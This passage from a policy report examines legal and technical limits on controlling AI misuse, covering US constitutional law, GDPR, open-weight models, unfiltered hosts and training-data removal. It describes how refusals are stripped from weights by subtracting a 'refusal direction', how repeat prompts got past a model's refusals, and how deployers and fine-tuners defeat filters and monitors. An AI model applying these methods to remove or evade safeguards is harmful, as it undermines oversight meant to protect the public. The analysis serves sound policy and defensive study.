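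According to Lu, the cloud companies showed no public sign of examining the models their customers trained. If a law required them to start, they would struggle to claim an independent purpose for doing so. Operators of hosted models could claim one more easily, because they already scan requests to enforce their own rules. That claim would be weaker if Congress told them to search for something new, such as opinions on immigration.

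Anthropic's June commitments create an intermediate case. Anthropic already filtered and stored requests for its own reasons before the order. But it now reports malicious activity under a commitment to the government, which has threatened to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments. A defendant whom Anthropic reported could plausibly argue that it was acting as a government agent.

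If a company searches on its own initiative, the police still need a warrant to search further than it did. US appeals courts disagree about how this applies to automated flags. Two have held that investigators needed a warrant to open flagged material that no employee had viewed, and two have allowed them to open it without one. One of the courts that allowed it relied on the accuracy of Google's system for flagging matches with known images. That reasoning does not apply well to prompts, because such a match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score. If most flags are false, an officer who reads a flagged conversation learns a great deal that the software had not established. Operators can reduce this problem by having staff read conversations before reporting them, though users then lose some privacy.

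The Fourth Amendment also applies only where people have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encryption to a lock, because customers who keep their own keys have taken steps to exclude everyone, including the cloud company. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the subject, disagrees and compares encrypted text to a message in a foreign language, which the police may translate if they can. Lu's argument applies well to requests processed in an enclave but poorly to ordinary ones, which the operator's computers have to read to answer.

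Ordinary prompts more closely resemble email. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their emails even though the provider can access them. But under an older rule, people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party. Lu concludes that this rule probably still covers records such as the amount of computing power used, but not encrypted content. For hosted models, the equivalent records would be token counts, times and account details. Records and content are harder to separate than they seem, because data about encrypted traffic can reveal something about its content, as the Whisper Leak study showed.

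Terms of service can weaken a user's position further. Lu found that the large cloud companies did not tell customers that they would monitor content for the police, so customers had probably not agreed to it. Operators of hosted models, by contrast, often state that they review prompts and may report them. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. Privilege is a separate doctrine, but prosecutors could use the same reasoning to argue that users have no expectation of privacy.

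#### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts generally let the government require them to report facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to disclose. Lu thinks a duty to report computing power would pass this test, but a duty to judge whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes might not, because the company would be giving an opinion. By the same argument, an operator would be reporting a fact if it disclosed that an account sent 40,000 prompts in a day, but expressing a judgement if it certified that the user was probably planning an attack.

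Lu also argues that the government can't force a cloud company to write software that breaks its own encryption. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, and a company that has promised privacy would have to act against its promise. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way and the court never fully resolved the question. Critics reply that such code is functional rather than expressive. If Lu is right, the government couldn't require a back door in private inference systems. Users of ordinary hosted models would gain little, because the operator can already read their text.

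A law requiring operators to block certain answers would raise a different First Amendment question, since it would restrict speech instead of compelling it. A US version of China's political rules would almost certainly be struck down if courts treat a model's answers as speech, but they haven't settled whether to do so. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. A narrow ban on detailed instructions for biological weapons would have a much better chance of being upheld than a broad ban on dangerous subjects.

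### Limits in EU data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead protects information based on whether it is about an identifiable person. It covers almost any stored conversation that an operator can link to a person, including an employee using a company account, but it has little to do with how many chips a company rents.

The operator needs a lawful basis for storing and checking the text. It can rely on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse if the checks are necessary and users' interests do not outweigh that interest. It must also collect no more data than it needs and delete the data when it is no longer needed. Prompts about health, religion or politics get extra protection, which complicates filtering because a filter has to scan every prompt to find the few dangerous ones.

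A government can provide a lawful basis by passing a law that requires the checks, but the EU's Court of Justice examines whether such laws are proportionate. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, though not their content, for six months to two years. In *Schrems* (2015), the court added that giving public authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to private life. A law that made operators store every prompt for the police would therefore be very hard to defend, though an order to preserve one suspect's conversations would be much easier.

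The GDPR can also restrict what US courts obtain. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, though the company may still transfer the data if it has another legal ground. An American operator with European users may therefore face a US order that it can't easily reconcile with its duties in Europe.

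Article 22 of the GDPR may also restrict automated bans. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made solely by software if the effects are legal or similarly significant. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Losing an account that someone's job depends on might qualify, though a single refused prompt is probably too minor. Where an exception permits an automated decision, the person can usually still ask for a human to review it.

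These rights belong to the person the data describes, even if that person is not the operator's customer. If the technician worked in Europe and OpenAI had blocked her identifier by mistake, she could ask OpenAI for the data about her even though she had no account. But OpenAI might hold that data only under a scrambled code. She would then have to get the code from the software firm and show that it was hers before OpenAI could find her records.

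## Where controls on requests do not reach

All the controls described so far work only if the request passes through an operator willing to check it. If the technician's university ran a model on its own server, her question about the bacterial culture would never reach an outside company's classifier.

People can avoid filtering by downloading an open-weight model and running it privately, or by paying a host that advertises unfiltered access. The controls also fail if the operator is planning the harm, as a government with its own data centres might be. A regulator can give orders to a commercial host, but it may never learn that someone is running a model privately, and a hostile state can ignore its orders.

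### Running a model privately

A developer permanently gives up most of its means of control when it publishes a model's weights. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on copies already downloaded or withdraw the model.

Trained refusals stay in the weights, but users can remove them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed how in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They recorded a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. If r is this difference scaled to length 1, then replacing each activation h with

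h′ = h − (r·h)r

removes the part of h that points along r, and the model mostly stops refusing. The same change can be built into the weights without any retraining. It worked on 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion weights.

Some models rarely refuse harmful requests even without this treatment. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

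Size is a bigger obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so few people could run the model at home. Most would have to rent a server from a cloud company, which knows who is paying and for how long but normally doesn't see the prompts. Ansari also describes networks such as Petals, which split a request among many people's computers. A regulator could at least identify such a network. The only option Ansari sees for a model on one private machine is controls built into the chips.

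### Unfiltered access as a product

Users who can't run a large model themselves can buy unfiltered access from a host. One such host, Abliteration.ai, is named after a common term for altering a model's weights to remove refusals. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers a modified version of GLM-5.3 to security testers, content moderation teams and defence contractors, among others. Customers whose software already calls OpenAI's models can switch by changing the API key and web address.

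The company also sells a gateway that can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request, under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." The customer writes the rules, so a hospital could remove patients' details before a prompt reaches the model, but someone planning an attack would allow every request. The company stores no text by default, so if it later learned of an attack, it would probably have no prompts to search.

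A government could require a company that hosts an open-weight model to filter requests or keep records. Customers might then move to a host in another country, since anyone with enough hardware can offer the same model.

### Ansari's twelve adversaries

Ansari's readiness ratings assume that the operator follows the rules. In a separate analysis, Ansari drops this assumption and rates each of the twenty mechanisms against adversaries in four roles, each at low, medium and high capability. The developer trains the model, the deployer serves it to others (and so is usually the operator), the user sends requests, and the fine-tuner retrains the model or builds software around it. Each rating is adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable.

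| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 mechanisms adequate | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 of 20 mechanisms adequate | 2 | 0 |

Output filtering is adequate in two of the twelve cases, the low-capability user and the low-capability deployer. It is partial in five and inadequate in five. A more capable deployer can switch the filter off, and a more capable fine-tuner can train the model not to trigger it.

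Rate limiting is also adequate in two cases, but it is partial in four, inadequate in none and not applicable in six. It has no inadequate ratings partly because it is meant to control less than a filter is, so these ratings don't mean that rate limits stop more misuse. Ansari uses "not applicable" when an adversary's actions fall outside what a mechanism is meant to control, and most of these ratings concern developers and fine-tuners, who do their work before anyone sends a request.

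The ratings are also generous because Ansari usually rates the most protective design when companies have built a mechanism in different ways. They therefore reflect what a regulator could achieve by requiring that design everywhere, whereas a real attacker can choose the company with the weakest design.

None of the twenty mechanisms is fully adequate against a highly capable deployer such as a state. Seventeen are inadequate because a state can run the model on its own computers and report whatever it likes about it. Three are partly adequate: proof from isolated hardware of what code ran, signed tool calls, and rate limits. The first two rely on cryptography that even a state can't easily forge, though it might steal the signing keys. Ansari includes rate limits because a deployer must still use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That is doubtful if the state has enough chips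 of its own, and it wouldn't need paying customers to attack a power grid.

#### What survives fine-tuning

Retraining a model removes some controls and leaves others in place, depending on where the control runs and who runs the model afterwards.

| Control | If the retrained model runs on an operator's platform | If someone runs it privately |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | Lost | Lost |
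| Rules and sandboxes that limit an agent's actions | Survive unless the fine-tuner controls that software | The user decides |
| Separate classifiers, rate limits and account suspension | Survive | Absent |

Ansari rates output filtering as inadequate against medium- and high-capability fine-tuners because the rating covers the whole mechanism, including the parts inside the model. Separate classifiers on an operator's own servers therefore deserve a higher rating when considered alone.

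Tests that compare a model with its original version can reveal that someone has retrained it. Ansari rates capability reports as adequate against fine-tuners at every level but marks this rating for reconsideration, because a skilled fine-tuner could skip the test or submit a different model.

### How far open-weight models trail

How much these gaps matter depends on what people can do with the models that the controls don't cover. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a broad index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

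The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a figure from release day understates how far behind open-weight models usually are. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, using its own index.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the closed models from six to seven months earlier.

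| Estimate | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General ability, best US model | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | General ability | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

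*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not.

An average lag can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model couldn't complete the most difficult stages of exploitation, although its safeguards didn't block the attempts.

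In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. In June, the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, but less than five months later anyone in the world could download a model with similar results on these tests.

### What a few months are worth

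When open-weight models lag behind closed ones, defenders have time to find and repair flaws with a closed model before attackers can use an equally capable one without safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners began using Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers GLM-5.3 the open-weight model that reached Mythos's level. Its weights came out less than six months after the partners started.

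Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair. Suppose defenders publish a repair on the first day, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it every 60 days (an invented rate). About a third of the computers would still be vulnerable after 93 days, and about a tenth after six and a half months. The extra months help a lot in this example, but some computers remain exposed in both cases.

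Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Firefox's developers publish some fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. According to Lambert, one exploit let an attacker take files from the computer of anyone who visited a particular website, though the attacker would still have to get people to visit it. A model that can understand a fix doesn't need to be able to find the flaw on its own, so defenders can lose their head start if updates reach users slowly.

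### The argument that filters only displace misuse

If attackers can switch to an unfiltered model, a filter on a hosted one may do little except interrupt honest users, as Bianco argues in the case of security analysts. Suppose the hosted model would complete a harmful task with probability a, and the best unfiltered model with probability b. Blocking the task on the hosted model then lowers an attacker's chance of completing it by at most a − b. When an open-weight model does the task equally well, the filter does not reduce the chance of success for an attacker who knows this, but honest users still lose time.

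The attacker may save money by switching. One long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models didn't always get as far, but on tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both completed every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12.

Defenders of filters can reply that a − b is still large for the hardest tasks, which may also be the most dangerous. Besides the price of tokens, an attacker who uses an open-weight model must either learn to run a very large model or trust a little-known host with evidence of a crime. Many attackers do neither. The attackers whose campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025 chose Claude although open-weight models were available, and Anthropic could detect them only because their requests passed through its systems.

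The reply is strongest for new abilities and weakens as open-weight models catch up. An operator should therefore keep checking what those models can do and stop blocking requests that they can handle equally well. Detection may still justify keeping some records, but not refusing the request.

It is also unclear how much harm the delay has prevented. Lambert argued in October 2026 that if Mythos's weights had leaked in April, attacks would have accelerated but society would have been "more or less fine". Lambert's main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without a visible disaster. A wave of serious software flaws, nicknamed "Black October", followed within weeks. Lambert largely kept the same view but admitted to being nervous about it. The wave doesn't settle the question, because a rise in reported flaws can mean defenders are finding them first, and successful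 attacks may stay hidden for months.

### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning dangerous abilities. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro after noticing that the model's hacking skills rose steadily during later training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

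It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
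| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the skill evidently came from learning to program well, which Moonshot did not want to prevent. AISI's tests on simulated networks, where the released model matched Mythos 5, also suggest that the removal had a limited effect.

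According to Maier, Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to extend the limits of what any model could do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Under Moonshot's principle, a developer can choose the lag between closed and open models by waiting to release its weights until closed models have been public for long enough. This works only if every developer of strong open-weight models waits, and DeepSeek's model already scored higher on Moonshot's test.

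Removal may work better for specialised knowledge than for a general skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models' other abilities didn't noticeably suffer, and the missing knowledge was hard to restore, even by retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get some help.

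Removing a skill from a model's weights affects everyone who downloads the model. Anthropic can loosen Fable's filters for a security firm it has vetted, but Moonshot can restore a missing skill for one user only by giving that user different weights, which the user could then share.
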